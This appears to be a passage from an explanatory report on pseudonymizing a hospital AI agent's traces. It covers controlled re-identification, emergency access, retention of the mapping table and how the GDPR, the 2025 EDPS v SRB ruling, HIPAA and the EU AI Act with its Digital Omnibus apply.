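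A reviewer who needs a real identity submits a request that specifies the stand-in, the reason and the detail needed. A reviewer trying to stop a dangerous prescription, for example, may need only the phone number of the patient's family doctor. A second person approves the request, the records officer provides that one detail, and the permission expires within a day or so.

The lookup log then records who asked, who approved, the reason, the details revealed and the time. It should identify the patient only by her stand-in, because a list of real names next to reasons such as "suspected overdose" would be another sensitive file to protect. The log should also keep lookups by people separate from those by the mediator. The mediator may restore thousands of names a day, and one improper request could easily be missed among them.

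#### Emergency access

Some errors are too urgent to wait for approval to look up a patient's identity. Suppose a reviewer notices at two in the morning that the agent's summary told [PERSON_1] to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week. An emergency procedure should let the doctor on duty enter a reason and see her name at once, and someone else should check the lookup the next working day.

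Staff may start to use this route only because it is faster. The hospital can watch for this by tracking the share of lookups made as emergencies. If that share is large, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow.

#### Letting patients challenge a decision

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how organizations control what agents may do. They argue that each important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found that few documented systems reliably meet all three requirements.

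Pseudonymization makes a challenge harder to investigate because the complaint will contain a real name and the trace won't. If Helen Marsh complains that her follow-up visit was too late, the records officer has to search the mapping table by name, rather than by placeholder, to find the run in which she was [PERSON_1]. A separate index of runs by patient would speed this up, but it would need as much protection as the table.

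### When should the hospital destroy the table?

There is a good argument for destroying it early. A complete trace is itself a target because it gathers a patient's letter, older notes and test results, which the hospital would otherwise keep in several systems. A thief who obtains both the traces and the mapping table gets all of this with names attached, and even a well-guarded table can leak.

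But destroying the table makes some checks permanently impossible. Suppose the hospital discovers after two years that one version of its agent misread certain doses. The pseudonymized traces would show that 40 patients had received wrong instructions, but the hospital might have no way to find out who they were. It also couldn't answer a late complaint or compare a disputed summary with the chart it was based on.

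I would be a mistake to settle this with one rule for all data.

The hospital can keep each part only as long as it is needed. If patients have three years to bring a complaint, it could keep the table and the traces for three years, and longer for any case still open. After that it could destroy the table and its backups, and keep only totals for future bias tests.

This is easier when each run has its own table, because the hospital can delete one patient's link without affecting the others. If the whole hospital uses a single keyed hash, it must either keep the key, which leaves every trace reversible, or destroy it, which makes all further checks impossible.

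After the table is gone, someone may still be able to identify the patient. If the record system's log shows that the agent opened Helen Marsh's chart at 10:02, and a trace shows a request for [RECORD_1] at 10:02, anyone with both can match them. The trace also describes a harbor pilot with Takayasu arteritis, which could be enough to identify her. A hospital that wants to keep traces for longer should treat them as identifiable.

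### European privacy law

Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, pseudonymization means processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information. The organization must keep that information separate and protect it with technical and organizational measures. A trace that contains both [PERSON_1] and the restored booking for Helen Marsh would not meet this definition, because the information that identifies her is in the same file.

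Pseudonymized data remain personal data for the hospital, because it can link the stand-ins back to real identities. There was a long dispute over whether they are also personal data for a model provider that doesn't have the mapping table. The main ruling on this question came from a case about the SRB's comments.

#### EDPS v SRB

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB had to decide whether its former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation. It invited their comments and sent some of the comments, with codes instead of names, to the consulting firm Deloitte. Five people complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023.

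On appeal, the EDPS (2025) argued that the comments were personal data, even if Deloitte could not access the table linking codes to names, because the SRB could identify their authors.

The EU Court of Justice accepted only part of this argument on 4 September 2025. According to the court's press release on *EDPS v SRB* (2025), pseudonymized data are not personal data in every case and for every person. If the stand-ins effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them. The court set aside the 2023 judgment and sent the case back to the General Court.

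The ruling interprets the privacy law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymization in the same words. A European hospital should therefore assume it must tell patients which companies receive their letters, even if those companies see only stand-ins.

Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, withholding the key from a recipient is not enough to stop the data being personal data for that recipient. The recipient must also be unable to identify the person by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. A model provider whose agent can search the web might well identify a harbor pilot with Takayasu arteritis, so Helen Marsh's letter would probably still be personal data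 for that provider. A letter about a patient with high blood pressure and no stated occupation might not be. A hospital can't easily sort thousands of letters this way, so it is safer to treat all of them as personal data.

#### The regulators' guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued a draft of its *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) eight months before the ruling. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines*, the draft treats data as personal if the organization "or someone else" can link them back to an individual. This is hard to reconcile with the court's view that whether data are personal can depend on who receives them. The board held a meeting with 115 participants in December 2025 to discuss the ruling, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes the guidelines as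 still in progress in February 2026.

According to the draft, pseudonymization can help an organization meet the GDPR's requirements on security and on building privacy into a system's design. It can also support the organization's claim to a legitimate interest in using the data, though the organization must still meet the law's other conditions.

Patients also keep the right to see their data. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* reports that this right covers pseudonymized data unless the organization can show that it cannot identify the person. The hospital should therefore be able to find Helen Marsh's traces if she asks, as long as the mapping table exists. The GDPR forbids keeping data in identifiable form longer than its purpose requires, so the hospital needs a documented reason for each retention period, such as the time limit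 for complaints.

### US privacy law

The audit controls in HIPAA's Security Rule require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. This requirement covers the mapping table, which contains patients' identifiers, and the record system that the agent searches. It also covers the traces, unless the hospital has de-identified them by one of HIPAA's two routes. Replacing only the names wouldn't satisfy Safe Harbor, one of those routes, because the dates of Helen Marsh's stay would remain.

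The rule doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a hospital could comply with a log that lacks the details needed to answer the questions Nian and colleagues pose. It does require hospitals to review their logs regularly, give each user a unique identity and have a procedure for accessing patient data in an emergency. Hospitals must keep the required documentation for six years, but the rule sets no explicit period for raw activity logs.

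If a hospital uses a code to identify a patient in de-identified records again, that record falls under HIPAA once more.

Rijo explains that California's consumer privacy law exempts de-identified data only if the company holding it publicly promises not to re-identify anyone and binds every recipient to the same terms. A company that keeps a mapping table to put real customer names back into its agent's answers could hardly make that promise, so it should assume that its pseudonymized records are still personal information.

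### The EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires the organizations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly privacy law, provides otherwise. That minimum is too short for a hospital whose patients have three years to complain.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The article doesn't require them to see real names. But if redaction makes two patients look like one, as it did in the trace of the Helen Marsh and Joan Tilley mix-up, the hospital would struggle to argue that its reviewers can interpret what the agent did.

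Many hospital agents may fall outside these rules. An agent that only books visits and drafts summaries, for example, is probably not high-risk. An agent that sorts emergency patients by urgency is high-risk, and a drug-checking agent could be if the law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation left the GDPR unchanged, although the European Commission had separately proposed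 amending it in November 2025.

The Omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. The GDPR restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organizations that use AI systems, and to systems that aren't high-risk. A hospital could therefore rely on Article 4a to compare how an agent it bought treats different ethnic groups.

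The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough for the test.
- The hospital protects the data with measures that include pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, and the hospital documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The hospital deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
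- The hospital records why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a hospital from sending the ethnicity file to an outside model provider for analysis. Under the deletion rule, the hospital also can't keep the file indefinitely in case it wants to run another test. Article 4a is only a permission. It doesn't require most users of AI to look for bias, so a hospital that deletes ethnicity from its logs and never tests its agent doesn't violate this article.

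The main rules stand as follows in December 2026:

| Rule | Main effect on an agent that handles patient records | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Pseudonymized records remain personal data for the hospital | Yes, in the EU |
| HIPAA's Security Rule | The hospital must log and review activity in systems with patient data | Yes, in the US |
| AI Act, Article 4a | The hospital may use sensitive data to test for bias, under conditions | Yes, in the EU |
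| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | High-risk systems need logs and human oversight | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private hospital that installs a triage agent in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet the AI Act's rules on logs and oversight, though the GDPR would still apply to every record the agent reads.
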